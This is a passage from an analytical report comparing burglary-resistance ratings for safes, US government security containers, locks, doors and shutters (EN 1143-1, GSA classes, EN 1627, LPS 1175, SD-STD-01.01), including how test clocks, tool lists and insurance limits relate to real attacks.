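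The certifiers then tried to measure the disagreement. ECB's *Comparability of Testing and Certification in Europe* (2018) announced that two laboratories, Istituto Giordano and Applus+, had retested products that a third had tested for certification. The comparison covered how each laboratory planned and documented an attack and how it used the tools. ECB called this a successful first step but gave no scores, so an insurer couldn't tell from the announcement how closely the laboratories agreed.

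A larger comparison called SECOTA followed in March and April 2019. a&s Adria's *Rigorous SECOTA test for the security of safes* reports that laboratories from six countries would each carry out 35 identical tests, under independent supervision, on specimens ranging from plain metal sheets to reinforced sandwich walls. The participants planned to discuss the results internally and then announce that they had taken part. Participation alone is weak evidence of quality, since a laboratory could take part and do badly. Identical tests can also show differences in skill with a grinder or a torch, but not whether one laboratory would have spotted a weak point that another missed, which is a likely source of error.

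### New tools and optional marks

A fixed list of tools goes out of date as burglars find new methods. CEN's usual answer has been an optional test with its own mark, which the manufacturer can add after the grade:

- **EX**, for safes and strongrooms from Grade II up, covers solid explosives.
- **GAS**, for cash-machine safes from Grade II up, covers explosive gas.
- **CD**, for safes from Grade IV up and strongrooms from Grade VIII up, covers diamond core drills, which cut out a cylinder of wall.
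- **T2**, for all grades, covers a newer list of cutting, drilling and hammering tools.

The EX and GAS tests combine a detonation with a tool attack, and the safe must still reach a minimum score after the blast. For a Grade III EX safe the minimum is only 6 RU, or 5% of the 120 RU that the grade requires for complete access, and the ratio is about the same for the other grades. The blast alone should therefore not open a safe with either mark, but the damaged safe may resist for only a minute or so more. The 2012 edition introduced the gas test after thieves had begun to use gas against cash machines. It also made the EX test stricter. Before 2012, a safe failed only if the attackers gained complete access after the blast, but now it fails if they can make a hole large enough for an arm.

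The CD test requires 1,000 RU for partial access to a safe of any grade, or about an hour of drilling at 15 RU per minute. The ordinary test requires only 120 RU for partial access to a Grade IV safe. The committee had to correct an earlier version of the CD test. According to a 2007 proposal on Genorma, a standards website, trial attacks on strongroom walls had shown that the criteria didn't match how criminals worked at the scene.

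The 2019 edition introduced T2. *T2 certification*, an article by Brookes for the safe-maker Chubbsafes, lists the new tools. They include disc cutters of 1,350 watts instead of 800, with thinner and more abrasive discs, and hard-tipped circular saws and hole cutters from ordinary DIY shops. The thermal lances and concrete-breaking hammers are also more powerful. When laboratories tried these tools on existing products, some high-grade models lost up to two grades, so a Grade V safe might offer only Grade III protection. A two-grade drop means the new tools cut at least one of the safe's two scores by a third or more.

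Chubbsafes sells T2 safes, and Brookes says the results for individual models are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many lost two grades. Brookes also says there is no evidence that burglars are defeating the certified products now in use. Still, better tools almost certainly lower the grades, because they cut faster.

Because T2 is optional, manufacturers can still earn a plain Grade V with the older tool list. Existing certificates therefore keep their value, and insurers don't have to reclassify every safe they cover. But two new safes can both be Grade V when only one has been tested against tools that any burglar can buy, so buyers have to know that a missing T2 matters.

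CEN is revising the standard again. According to BSI's *NWIP for the Revision of EN 1143-1 Secure storage units*, the proposal that started the work, attacks with hydraulic tools have become more common, although they aren't yet the main method. The proposal calls for a test to be ready before they increase further. The 2012 edition treated some hydraulic equipment as an aid that added a fixed number of RU per use, with no timing. DIN's *Wertbehältnisse* (2026), the contents list of the German draft, shows a separate hydraulic test with its own mark, HYD, and T2 remains a separate mark. The proposal also covers smaller safes, network-connected locks, and the plinths on which some safes stand.

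DIN, the German standards body, issued the draft on 31 July 2026 and took comments until 29 October, according to its *Secure storage units* (2026). CEN's *Secure storage units* (2026) lists a formal vote after the comment stage, and the 2019 edition applies in the meantime. Burglars were using hydraulic tools before the committee began writing the test, and it will be several more years before many safes in shops have the HYD mark.

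### Insurers' limits

Most buyers learn about the grades through their insurance. In Britain, each grade corresponds to an amount of cash that an insurer should cover if the owner leaves it in the safe overnight. Which? Trusted Traders' *Should you choose a digital or key-operated safe* gives £6,000 for Grade 0. The Malaysian edition of the standard reprints a British scale in euros from a certifier's website. Nauta, which sells safes, publishes limits that it says insurers use, and its limits for valuables are twice those for cash. The safe-maker Wertheim (2025) lists recommended sums for Germany and Austria.

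| Grade | British scale in the Malaysian edition | Nauta, cash | Wertheim, business | Wertheim, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | €15,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 | €65,000 |
| II | €26,000 | €25,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| III | €51,000 | €45,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| IV | €88,000 | €75,000 | €150,000 | €400,000 |

Insurance cover for the contents of the same Grade III safe can range from €45,000 to €200,000. Some of this spread reflects differences in contents and premises, since cash is easier to spend than jewellery and a shop is a more obvious target than a home. Wertheim also doubles every sum if the safe is directly connected to a certified alarm system, so an alarm raises cover by about as much as one or two extra grades.

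Insurance cover rises faster than the resistance score. On the British scale, cover per RU of complete access rises from €300 at Grade I to about €540 at Grade V. Wertheim's business figures rise from €400 to about €930 per RU. This may be because each further grade excludes a larger share of burglars, few of whom have heavy tools and the skill to use them. But none of the scales comes with a calculation based on insurance claims, and custom may explain the figures just as well.

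The sums are not binding. Provinzial, a German insurer, tells customers that figures from makers and dealers are only guidance and its own office decides which grade a given sum requires. An insurer can also reassess a safe the customer already owns. On the British scale, Aviva's two-grade cut would have reduced the cover for a Grade III safe tested by an unrecognized laboratory from €51,000 to €15,000.

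Insurers can tolerate a rough scale because they spread their losses over many safes and can raise premiums when burglaries increase. Governments can't protect secrets this way, but an annex to Malaysia's edition of the standard recommends Grades IV and V for secret government documents and Grade V or higher for top secret ones. The test behind those grades excludes lock picking, which a spy would have more reason to use than a disc cutter.

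## US government containers and three kinds of entry

The US government tests its containers for classified papers against spies as well as burglars. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, writes the specifications, chooses the test laboratory and lists the products that pass. Each class of container has separate resistance times for up to three kinds of entry, which differ in the traces the attacker leaves. The times are in man-minutes and man-hours, which multiply the number of attackers by the time they work.

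Most new containers are Class 5 or Class 6. The table lists their times and the testers' tools, as given in GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Legal and Letter Size, Uninsulated, Security* (2000), an edition of the cabinet specification AA-F-358.

| Kind of entry | What it leaves | Class 5 | Class 6 | Testers' tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surreptitious | Nothing that a user or a qualified inspector would find | 20 man-hours | 20 man-hours | Any, up to 150 pounds in total |
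| Covert | Damage that an inspector would find but a user would not notice | 30 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes | Hand tools, drills up to 5,000 rpm, pressure rigs, a small propane or butane torch |
| Forced | Obvious damage | 10 man-minutes | No requirement | Non-powered tools only |

GSA has since revised the specification, but the times are the same in the current edition, according to the DoD Lock Program, a Navy-run office that advises military users on locks and safes.

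### Why a spy has a different clock

A stolen secret is often more useful to a spy if the owner doesn't know about the theft. An owner who finds a cabinet pried open can change the codes or cancel the operation described in the missing papers. If a spy photographs the papers and leaves no trace, the owner keeps relying on them, and the spy can return for new ones. Because entry without traces does more harm, there is reason to make it much harder than forced entry.

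The spy also has more time. Someone hammering at a steel drawer has to finish before anyone comes to look, but someone quietly turning a dial can work through the night and come back the next. Ten minutes of resistance would do very little to stop such an attacker. The 20 man-hours for surreptitious entry are 120 times the ten minutes for forced entry.

GSA's specifications do not set out this reasoning, but the range of classes fits it. GSA's *Cabinet, Security, Weapons Storage* (2007) requires 10 man-minutes of resistance to forced entry and none to covert or surreptitious entry. A stolen rifle would be missed at the next count even if the thief left no trace on the cabinet. Class 6 containers, by contrast, protect against covert and surreptitious entry but not forced entry. DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* describes Class 6 as typical for documents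 and maps, and Class 5 as typical for weapons, money and jewels, though Class 5 containers may also hold classified papers.

Resistance to force makes a cabinet heavy. A four-drawer, legal-size cabinet may weigh up to 1,214 pounds in Class 5 but only 609 in Class 6. An agency that buys the lighter cabinet does not know how long it would resist a crowbar, because nobody has to test that. The agency has to rely on something else, such as guard checks or an alarm, to stop a thief.

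The line between covert and forced entry depends on what GSA calls normal use. A user sees and touches the front and top of a cabinet, sees the sides and back without touching them, and neither sees nor touches the base. Entry through a hole drilled in the base can therefore count as covert even if the attacker leaves the hole open. An attacker who damages the front must hide the damage for the entry to count as covert, and GSA requires a textured finish that makes repairs hard to disguise. If the repair needs new parts or paint, the entry can be covert but not surreptitious.

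Success also depends on what the container holds. For a filing cabinet, entry means opening a drawer or making any gap from which material can be extracted. A slit wide enough for a sheet of paper would do, whereas UL's TL-15 test requires a hole of 6 square inches. For a weapons cabinet, the gap must be big enough for a weapon, and for a vault door, big enough for a person. The filing cabinet definition would not count a hole too narrow for paper but wide enough for a thin camera, even if a spy could read something through it.

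### The testers and their tools

The testers work for an agency that GSA designates. They get the construction drawings and enough time to study the design and develop attacks before the test starts. They can try as many methods as they like, but no more than two people may take part in an attempt at once. Manufacturers pay for the tests, as they do at UL, but may not watch them. If a cabinet fails, the government decides how much to tell the manufacturer.

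This arrangement removes one weakness of commercial ratings, because GSA's laboratory tests products the government itself will use and so has little reason to be lenient. But outsiders cannot judge how good the attacks were. GSA also reserves the right to test locks and vault doors against standards it keeps secret, and it discloses special techniques only to people who need to know.

Testers may use an electric drill when attempting covert entry but no powered tools when attempting forced entry. The 10 man-minutes of forced-entry resistance therefore do not apply to a thief with a cordless grinder, a tool UL's testers may use in the TL-30 test. The rule may once have matched a typical intruder, who had a sledgehammer and a crowbar and could not count on finding a power socket. Battery tools have made that assumption much less realistic, but the restriction is still in the 2007 specification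 for weapons cabinets, which the DoD Lock Program's *Federal Specifications and Qualified Products Lists (QPL)* lists as current.

The closest commercial equivalent of the forced-entry test is probably UL's five-minute Level I test for home gun safes. GSA allows two testers instead of UL's one, and much bigger hand tools, but no drill.

In the surreptitious tests, the attacker is far better equipped, and more likely to be a foreign intelligence service than a burglar. Testers may use any device within the weight limit. In a separate radiation test, they take radiographs of the cabinet, using radioactive isotopes or any other source they judge effective, and try to work out the combination from the images. The cabinet fails if they get in this way within 20 man-hours.

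GSA's *Door, Vault, Security* (2000) applies nearly the same rules to vault doors. Class 5-V doors have the same three rated times as Class 5 cabinets. Class 5-A doors, for armouries, have no rated time for surreptitious entry, which is again consistent with treating weapons differently from papers. According to the label on every door, the protection applies only to the door "and not to the vault proper", so the owner needs separate evidence that the walls resist entry.

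### A clock that keeps running

UL's clock runs only while a tool is in use, but GSA's starts when the testers pick up their equipment to approach the container. It keeps running while they change or repair tools and stops only for safety precautions and rest.

The difference can decide whether a container passes. Suppose one tester gets in after 20 minutes of tool use and a 12-minute pause to change a broken bit. UL would count only the 20 minutes, so the container would fail a 30-minute test. GSA would count 32 man-minutes, so the same container would pass the 30 man-minute test for covert entry.

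A minute of resistance is therefore easier for a manufacturer to achieve under GSA's timing than under UL's. GSA's timing is also closer to the time a guard would have. A design that forces attackers to keep switching tools improves a GSA result but not a UL one.

Neither clock includes the time a real spy needs to rest during 20 hours of work, or to get into and out of the building. The spy also has to leave before the staff arrive, so the elapsed time could easily be several nights.

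### What 10 man-minutes means for two attackers

Two people use up 10 man-minutes in 5 minutes, so two thieves could break into a Class 5 cabinet in just over five minutes and the cabinet would still meet its rating.

It is unclear whether GSA's laboratory counts this way. The cabinet specification allows two testers but gives no rule for adding up their time. It defines "man-minute working time" as the period during which an entry test is in progress, less the excluded pauses. The laboratory could multiply that period by the number of testers, so that two people use up 10 man-minutes in five minutes. Or it could count the period itself, in which case the cabinet has to resist two people for 10 minutes. The DoD Lock Program's table of classes lists only "10 minutes" and "20 hours". Because the wording permits the first reading, five minutes is the safer assumption for anyone planning a response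 around the label.

Dividing the man-hours between people also doesn't work for every attack. Two people can pry at opposite corners of a drawer, but only one at a time can turn a dial. If a laboratory counts both people in the room, two experts taking turns at a lock use up their 20 man-hours after only 10 hours of manipulation, while a single expert would manipulate it for the full 20. Adding a second tester could therefore make the test easier to pass.

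An owner also cannot use the specification to predict what three or four thieves would achieve. They might finish sooner or get in each other's way.

### The lock

For most containers, the 20 man-hours depend heavily on the lock, which has its own specification, FF-L-2740. The specification's current main text, GSA's *Locks, Combination, Electromechanical* (2011), requires the lock to resist three surreptitious attacks for 20 man-hours each: manipulation, radiological analysis and "emanations analysis", which means learning the combination from sounds, faint images left on the display or other signals. The lock must also resist covert entry for 30 man-minutes when the attacker can reach only the dial and its spindle.

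Testers may use computers and automatic dialling machines. Blaze reports that such machines can open most three-number mechanical locks overnight or over a weekend. FF-L-2740 requires at least a million combinations that a user can set. If all are distinct, a machine would need to try about 14 a second to cover them in 20 hours (1,000,000 / 72,000 seconds), which is implausible for a device that has to turn a dial. An attacker would do better to look for signals that narrow the search, so the requirement on emanations may matter more than the number of combinations.

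GSA asks for forty samples and divides the test locks into two groups of at least four. Both groups go through vibration, salt spray, shock and 10,000 openings before the laboratory runs the security tests, so the result should hold for a worn lock as well as a new one.

Some threats do not suit a timed test. The locks contain microprocessors, and someone could alter the software at the factory or during shipping. A lock with altered software might resist every attack in the laboratory and still open for the person who changed it. GSA therefore requires the maker to hold a Top Secret facility clearance and to hand over the source code and a tool for verifying the software in finished locks. The basic style of lock has no data port and generates its own power, typically when the user turns the dial. Researchers have nonetheless found weaknesses in government-grade locks.

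After GSA approves a product, it keeps testing samples from regular production. It removes a cabinet or vault door from its list of qualified products if somebody develops a successful attack "within the framework of the specification", which would exclude an attack with a forbidden tool. GSA leaves out that condition for locks, so any technique that defeats a lock should disqualify it.

### From black labels to red

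Around 1990, GSA rewrote the requirements and changed the lettering on its labels from black to red. The DoD Lock Program dates the change to October 1990, while *GSA-Approved Security Containers* (2010), an anonymous blog post, dates it to March 1991. The post also reports that the time for surreptitious entry into Class 5 and 6 containers rose from 30 man-minutes to 20 man-hours.

That looks like a fortyfold improvement, but much of it came from new definitions. According to the DoD Lock Program, "surreptitious" had previously included "covert". The blog post's list of older classes also shows that the lock already had to resist manipulation and radiological attack for 20 man-hours. Putting the two together gives this comparison for Class 5:

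| Attack | Black label | Red label |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or radiographing the lock | 20 man-hours | 20 man-hours |
| Other entry without a trace | 30 man-minutes | 20 man-hours |
| Entry with hidden damage | 30 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes |
| Forced entry | 10 man-minutes | 10 man-minutes |

The only row that changed covers methods such as slipping a tool past the lock without leaving a mark. The same number can also represent a harder test, since the newer lock specification allows testers to use dialling machines and computers. But a buyer who compared only the two labels would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

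The US government is phasing out black-label containers. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the protection of classified information, issued the current timetable on 31 August 2026. Under ISOO (2026), agencies should already have stopped using Classes 2 to 4 for classified material. They may keep using black-label cabinets of Classes 1, 5 and 6 until 1 October 2028, and vault doors until 1 October 2035. GSA (2021) originally planned to retire the doors in 2028 as well, but ISOO (2022) concluded that this did not allow enough time to meet the costs.

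ISOO's reasons mostly concern the containers' age. Many show wear, parts are hard to find, and a broken mechanism can be dangerous or lock people out of their own files. In its 2021 slides, GSA also cites outdated steel plates, mechanical locks and, in some models, the lack of a lock box. GSA's *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing and Storage* (2015) requires such a box in newer map cabinets, with at least three-eighths of an inch of hardened steel on every side of the lock. Neither ISOO nor GSA gives a figure for how long an old container would resist a modern attack.

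Cost is one reason for the slow pace. MBA USA, which trains container inspectors, had warned that immediate withdrawal would strain the budgets of agencies and contractors. At this pace, some cabinets will be about 60 years old when their approval ends. Many may also have old locks, because contractors don't need to install an FF-L-2740 model until the existing lock fails.

### Losing approval and getting it back

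A GSA container is approved only while it has its outer label. If the label is missing, or someone has drilled or welded the container in an unauthorized way, it can no longer be used to store classified material. Under the DoD Lock Program's *Inspection FAQ*, a trained inspector can examine the container and relabel it if its security is intact. Even a container with a drilled drawer front can qualify if the repair follows a federal standard. Black-label containers cannot be relabelled.

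The inspector does not repeat the timed attack, because it would ruin the container. The new label therefore depends on the original test and on the inspector's judgement that the container still matches the specimen that passed. This is weaker evidence than a new test would give, but under the rules described earlier, UL and the European certifiers do not inspect individual safes in use.

Containers can stay in use after their model fails retests. In September 2017, GSA removed Fedsafes' Class 5 cabinets from its list. According to the DoD Lock Program, the cabinets had repeatedly given inconsistent results in periodic retests, and the company had not adequately resolved the problem. Agencies could no longer buy them, but ISOO's 2026 notice lets agencies keep the ones they have until the end date for their class. The Lock Program contradicts this on its inspection page, where it tells inspectors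 to remove the labels. ISOO's notice is the safer guide because ISOO oversees the rules, so agencies can continue to rely on the cabinets' 10 man-minute label despite the inconsistent retest results.

### Where the numbers came from

The cabinet and vault-door specifications set the times, but neither they nor ISOO's notice explains how the times were chosen. The 10 man-minutes might reflect how fast guards were expected to arrive, or how long a steel cabinet of tolerable weight could resist attack in the 1950s and 1960s. The older classes required 5 or 10 minutes against forced entry and 20 or 30 against surreptitious entry. These round figures suggest that the times were based more on judgement than on measurement.

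The origin of the 20 man-hour figure is clearer. Black-label containers were already rated to resist lock manipulation for 20 man-hours, and UL's Group 1 locks should likewise resist an expert for 20 hours. GSA probably extended the lock figure to all entry that leaves no trace when it rewrote the classes. This does not explain why the lock figure was 20 hours.

When GSA issued the current cabinet specification in February 2023, it had an opportunity to reconsider the times. MBA USA's *The Latest Revision of AA-F-358* describes the main changes as a new class for ships, the removal of a lock arrangement that nobody had made since the early 1990s, and the year of manufacture on the label.

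## Doors and windows rated by type of attacker

EN 1627, the European standard for burglar-resistant doors, windows, grilles and shutters, has six resistance classes, RC1 to RC6. Each class has an attacker profile, meaning the people, tools, knowledge and willingness to be noticed that a test or requirement assumes. An RC2 rating therefore specifies both the kind of burglar a door should resist and for how many minutes.

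### The burglar behind each class

The profiles in the table come from BFH's *Testing services for burglary resistance*, a page by an accredited Swiss test laboratory. The times come from Thermosash's *Resistance Classes According to DIN EN 1627-1630* (2022), a company's summary of the standards. The Singapore Police Force's *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* (2026) give the same range, 3 to 20 minutes. The tools for each class include those for the class below.

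| Class | Tools added | Resistance time (min) | Total test time (min) | What the burglar knows or expects | Noise and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | Body force, small simple tools | – | – | Opportunist who knows nothing about the door's strength or the likely haul | Avoids noise, takes little risk |
| RC2 | Screwdrivers, pliers, wedges, small handsaws | 3 | 15 | Opportunist who knows little about the door and nothing about the haul | Avoids noise, takes little risk |
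| RC3 | Crowbar, second screwdriver, small hammer, hand drill | 5 | 20 | Opportunist who knows something about the door but nothing about the haul | Has to consider noise, takes limited risks |
| RC4 | Heavy hammer, axe, chisels, battery drill | 10 | 30 | Experienced, expects a good haul | Less worried about noise, takes higher risks |
| RC5 | Electric drill, jigsaw, angle grinder with 125 mm disc | 15 | 40 | Very experienced and well prepared, expects a good haul | Not particularly worried about noise, takes high risks |
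| RC6 | Splitting maul, heavier power tools, grinder with 230 mm disc | 20 | 50 | Very experienced and very well prepared, expects a large haul | Not worried about noise, takes significant risks |

Thermosash gives the RC6 disc as 250 mm, but the laboratory's figure is probably the right one, since it carries out the tests.

CEN's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), better known as EN 1630, describes the method for the timed attack. Two companion tests measure how the product resists steady loads and impacts, and the timed attack is meant to find weaknesses that those tests miss. The laboratory mounts the door or window in a rigid frame, with the largest gap around it that the installation instructions allow. The test team has at least two members, but only one may attack an area in each test. The team films both a pre-test and the main test.

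Thermosash's summary lists no general resistance time for RC1, but EN 1630 requires a three-minute attack on RC1 products with a handle or similar device that works without a key. This is because a burglar might make a hole and operate the device from outside.

Testers attack the glass itself only in RC5 and RC6. In RC2 to RC4, they may attack whatever holds the glass in place but may not make their opening by attacking the glass, which must instead meet a separate standard. Two variants, RC1N and RC2N, have no glass requirement at the place of installation, although the laboratory tests them with laminated safety glass, so a buyer may install weaker glass than the specimen had. BFH recommends these variants only where a burglar would have trouble reaching the window, at least 3 metres above any surface to stand on and 1 metre to the side of it.

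### Why each class has two times

Under EN 1630, resistance time is net working time plus any tool changes of less than five seconds, such as swapping a screwdriver for a crowbar. Total test time is longer because it also includes longer tool changes, pauses in which the team studies the damage and decides what to do next, and the rest the team needs from heavy work such as swinging an axe.

The total also limits how long a team can keep trying. BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), a British standard with the same two clocks, ends a test when either one runs out. Suppose an attack on an RC3 door needs 4 minutes of tool use and 17 minutes of pauses. The 20-minute limit on total time would stop this 21-minute attack before it succeeded, even though it needs less than the required 5 minutes of tool use. A test that counted only tool use would record a successful attack after 4 minutes. The limit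 on total time therefore gives makers some credit for designs that force an attacker to stop and think.

In the earlier formula for elapsed time, *p* is the minutes of pause per minute of tool use. The limit allows a *p* of up to 4 for RC2, since 3 × (1 + 4) = 15, but only 1.5 for RC6. An owner should not count on an RC2 door lasting 15 minutes, because an attack that needs no pauses could open it in just over three minutes.

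### What the profile leaves untested

The test uses the tools and time in the burglar profile, but not the burglar's level of knowledge. The RC2 burglar knows little about the door, while CEN requires testers to know in detail how makers design such products and how burglars currently attack them. This makes the lower classes more demanding than their profiles suggest. The profiles describe more skilled burglars in each higher class, but EN 1630 sets the same requirements for testers' abilities in every class. It asks testers to use "reasonable but not excessive force", in keeping with the attack expected for that class, but the laboratory decides how much force that is.

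Noise affects the rating mainly through the choice of tools. The RC2 tool list has no angle grinder, which fits a burglar who avoids noise, but the resistance time is not adjusted for how loud the attack was, whereas the European score for safes is. The attacker profile helps an owner judge which burglars are likely to come, and the test measures how long the door resists their tools. The test does not measure whether a real burglar would give up after three minutes.

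EN 1630 does not directly cover lock picking, and it excludes surreptitious attacks on electric, electronic and electromagnetic parts. EN 1627 leaves out the access control system that signals an electric lock to open, though it notes that the wiring between the two also needs attention. A thief with a copied card could therefore open an RC4-certified office door in a second. GSA's containers have a separate 20 man-hour requirement for resisting entry that leaves no trace, but the RC classes have no such figure.

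The test also doesn't cover the walls, the roof, or how the door is fixed to the building. The Singapore Police Force recommends walls of at least 150 mm reinforced concrete for rooms that hold critical assets, since intruders will attack the weakest part.

### The British objection

The British committee for doors and windows voted against EN 1627, EN 1630 and the two companion standards, and appealed against their ratification. According to the foreword to BSI's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), the British edition of EN 1627, the committee objected because it believed that the standards did not address all known methods of burglary in the UK, specifically attacks on locks. It also believed that the tests lacked repeatability and reproducibility, so the same product might get a different result if retested or tested at another laboratory.

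BSI had to publish the standards anyway because it is a member of CEN. It directs readers to a British specification, PAS 24, one of the standards behind the security requirements for doors and windows in the building regulations of England, Wales and Scotland. BSI describes the attacker in PAS 24 as a casual or opportunist burglar who avoids noise and unnecessary risk, so PAS 24 is an alternative to the lower RC classes of EN 1627 but not to RC5 or RC6.

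CEN addresses both complaints in its foreword without mentioning the appeal. On locks, CEN says that EN 1627 already has requirements for locks, handles and cylinders. The timed attack does not assess these again, and CEN limited the attack methods and times accordingly. The 2021 edition also added a test in which the laboratory tries to pull the plug out of any lock cylinder that falls short of those requirements. On reproducibility, CEN says that EN 1630 describes how testers should use the tools in each set.

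The answer on locks is only partly convincing, because a lock can pass its own test and still be easy to attack in a particular door, for example if the handle leaves part of the cylinder exposed. Describing the use of tools should make laboratories' results more consistent, but it also gives testers less freedom to look for the fastest attack. Neither foreword gives results from several laboratories testing the same door, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

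BRE Global approaches reproducibility differently, by restricting who may test to its standard. Other organizations need its training, an assessment and a licence.

### LPS 1175: choosing tools and minutes separately

LPS 1175 covers doors, windows, fences, cabinets and many other barriers. It too used to have a single scale of security ratings, from SR1 to SR8. Issue 8, which Security Magazine dates to 2 January 2019, replaced these with a letter and a number. The letter stands for a tool kit and how many attackers there are, and the number is the minimum delay in minutes of net working time. Any of the eight letters can be combined with any of the six numbers, which makes 48 possible ratings, such as E5. The table shows where the eight old ratings fall, and a dash marks a combination that the old scale did not include.

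| Minutes | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | SR8 |
| 15 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 10 | – | – | – | SR4 | SR5 | SR6 | SR7 | – |
| 5 | – | – | SR3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | – | SR2 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | SR1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The total test time is at most 10 minutes for a one-minute rating, 15 for three, 20 for five and 30 for ten. For the two ratings longer than ten minutes, it is at most three times the working time.

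| Kit | Attackers | Tools per person | Examples of tools | Attack it represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 kg | Screwdriver, pliers, knife, short lever | Opportunist with easily concealed tools |
| B | 1 | 5 kg | Claw hammer, small bolt cutter, 3.6 V drill | More determined opportunist |
| C | 1 | 10 kg | Crowbar, axe, gas torch, 12 V drill | Deliberate attack on well-protected premises |
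| D | 1 | 20 kg | Sledgehammer, felling axe, 12 V grinder | Experienced attempt |
| E | 1 | 25 kg | 18 V grinder, circular saw, reciprocating saw | Experienced attempt |
| F | 2 | 25 kg | 36 V grinder and saws, pickaxe | Professional attempt on higher-value storage |
| G | 2 | 25 kg | Petrol chainsaw, petrol grinder | Stronger version of kit E |
| H | 2 | 25 kg | Oxyacetylene torch, concrete chainsaw, diamond core drill | Extreme means, short of vehicles, firearms or explosives |

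The weight limit represents what a burglar can carry. Testers pick their tools before each attack, and a pair can share what they bring. In kit H, a concrete chainsaw and a large petrol grinder may weigh 15 kg each, so it would take two people to bring both.

The testers have the maker's drawings and must choose the attacks they think will take the least working time. For most doors, they succeed if they pass an oval block 40 cm wide and 22.5 cm high through the opening. The block's area is about 110 square inches, slightly more than the 96 square inches used for vaults in the United States. The maker must not print the rating where an attacker could see it.

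Hilson writes in *Security Perimeters* that 95% of products fail their first attempt at certification. Hilson is sales director of a company that sells access barriers, and gives no data for the figure. If the figure is roughly right, an untested barrier will probably resist attack for less time than its maker believes.

A door's rating also depends on how people lock it. The full rating may apply only when every bolt and extra lock is engaged. If someone closes the door without engaging them all, the standard requires only A1, so a D10 door could resist a burglar with a screwdriver for little more than a minute.

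### A worked choice

Suppose a jeweller expects robbers to attack the shop's shutter with a sledgehammer and leave within two minutes, whether or not they get in. Kit D is the first to include a sledgehammer. Under the old ratings, the lowest one with that kit was SR4, which required ten minutes of resistance. The jeweller can now choose D3, which requires three minutes against the same tools, leaving a one-minute margin.

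IFSEC Global says this is one purpose of the new short ratings, which are closer to the time such robbers may be willing to spend. City Security Magazine's *An effective response to risk diversity* argues that choosing the two parts separately makes security cheaper. That seems plausible, since a shutter that must hold for three minutes should need less steel than one that must hold for ten.

But the choice of D3 depends on the jeweller's guess that robbers will stay only two minutes. If the street is empty at night and they stay for five, the shutter may fail even though it performs exactly as certified. Under the old ladder, BRE Global in effect made that guess for every buyer. The grid lets buyers make it themselves, which helps those who know how local thieves behave but may hurt those who don't.

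An owner who needs a longer delay can also combine barriers. For ten minutes against kit F, BRE Global thinks two F5 layers are a more likely solution than one F10 product. The two layers may delay burglars for more than ten minutes, because testers start on each product rested and with fresh tools, while burglars reach the second barrier with worn discs and partly used batteries.

### Six attackers

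The test in the US State Department's forced-entry standard, SD-STD-01.01, instead imitates a mob trying to force its way through a barrier, according to Thermosash's *US Department of State SD-STD-01.01* (2022). The standard has three levels of protection, for 5, 15 and 60 minutes. Two people attack at the first level and six at the other two, according to USACE's *Forced Entry Resistant Components* (2009), a guide specification for US military buildings. A table in the same guide lists two attackers for all three levels, but it is probably wrong, because Thermosash's summary also lists six at the upper levels.

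If everyone worked throughout, the three tests would take up to 10, 90 and 360 man-minutes. By the same measure, RC6 requires 20 man-minutes and H20 requires 40. Six people can't all work on one door lock at once, but they can take turns with the sledgehammer as they tire.

USACE compares the mob's tools to those in the second-lowest of the five threat levels that the US military uses for forced entry. The testers succeed when a rigid object measuring 12 by 12 by 8 inches fits through the opening. Components can also earn a bullet-resistance rating, which neither EN 1627 nor LPS 1175 offers.

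Even the LPS 1175 grid does not cover this attacker. It allows two people only from kit F upwards, so it has no rating for two people, let alone six, with sledgehammers and the other tools of kit D. BRE Global has tied team size, a third variable, to the tools. According to the Singapore Police Force, ASTM F3038, an American standard for mob attacks, also uses six people but limits them to hand tools.

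### A ladder or a grid

The higher the EN 1627 class, the more experience, tools and time the burglar is assumed to have. This works well if burglars do come in such types and the best-equipped are also willing to stay longest. A building rule can then name a single class, as could the Dutch rules that made burglar-resistant doors compulsory in new homes, and a homeowner can recognize the type of burglar described.

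The scale has no class for burglars who combine these qualities differently. Thieves with a grinder may want to leave within three minutes, but RC5, the lowest class tested with a grinder, requires a door to resist for fifteen. A door that resisted a grinder for eight minutes could be rated no higher than RC4, and its certificate would not mention the grinder. A burglar at an isolated holiday cottage might have only a screwdriver but all night to use it. RC2 guarantees only three minutes against a screwdriver, and the higher classes add time only when they also add heavier tools.

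The LPS 1175 grid covers both cases, with ratings such as E3 and A20, but it no longer ranks all products in a single order. D10 is clearly better than C5, since it covers stronger tools for longer. Whether C10 or D5 is better depends on the likely attacker. If each kit counts as stronger than the one before, 420 of the 1,128 possible pairs of ratings have no clear winner. Someone who writes a requirement must therefore specify both the tool kit and the time, and know enough about the likely attacker to justify them. BRE Global's descriptions of its kits also give much less detail than the RC profiles about what the burglar knows and how much risk he accepts.

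Minutes from the two systems are not interchangeable either, and the Singapore Police Force advises building owners not to compare standards directly. RC3 and C5 both mean five minutes of work within a 20-minute test, but C5 is harder. The C5 attacker may break the glass and use a gas torch, an axe and a battery drill, while the RC3 attacker has a crowbar and a hand drill and may not break the glass.

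Tool lists for doors go out of date, as those for safes do. Hilson criticizes EN 1627 because its RC5 and RC6 tools run on mains electricity, which few burglars will have where they want to cut. But a mains grinder is at least as hard on a door as a cordless one and never runs out of battery, so using one doesn't in itself weaken the test. The more serious problem is that the profiles for the lower classes assume opportunists don't carry grinders. Hilson says battery tools that cut as well as professional equipment now cost under £200, and police in the west of England have warned builders that thieves are using them. A burglar who otherwise fits the RC3 profile may own one, and neither an RC3 nor an RC4 door has a tested time against it.

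## Why delay counts only after detection

A vault door that lasts 30 minutes will stop burglars if guards arrive within 20. But the guards set out only when they learn of the attack. If the burglars have already been cutting for 25 minutes by then, only 5 minutes of the door's resistance are left.

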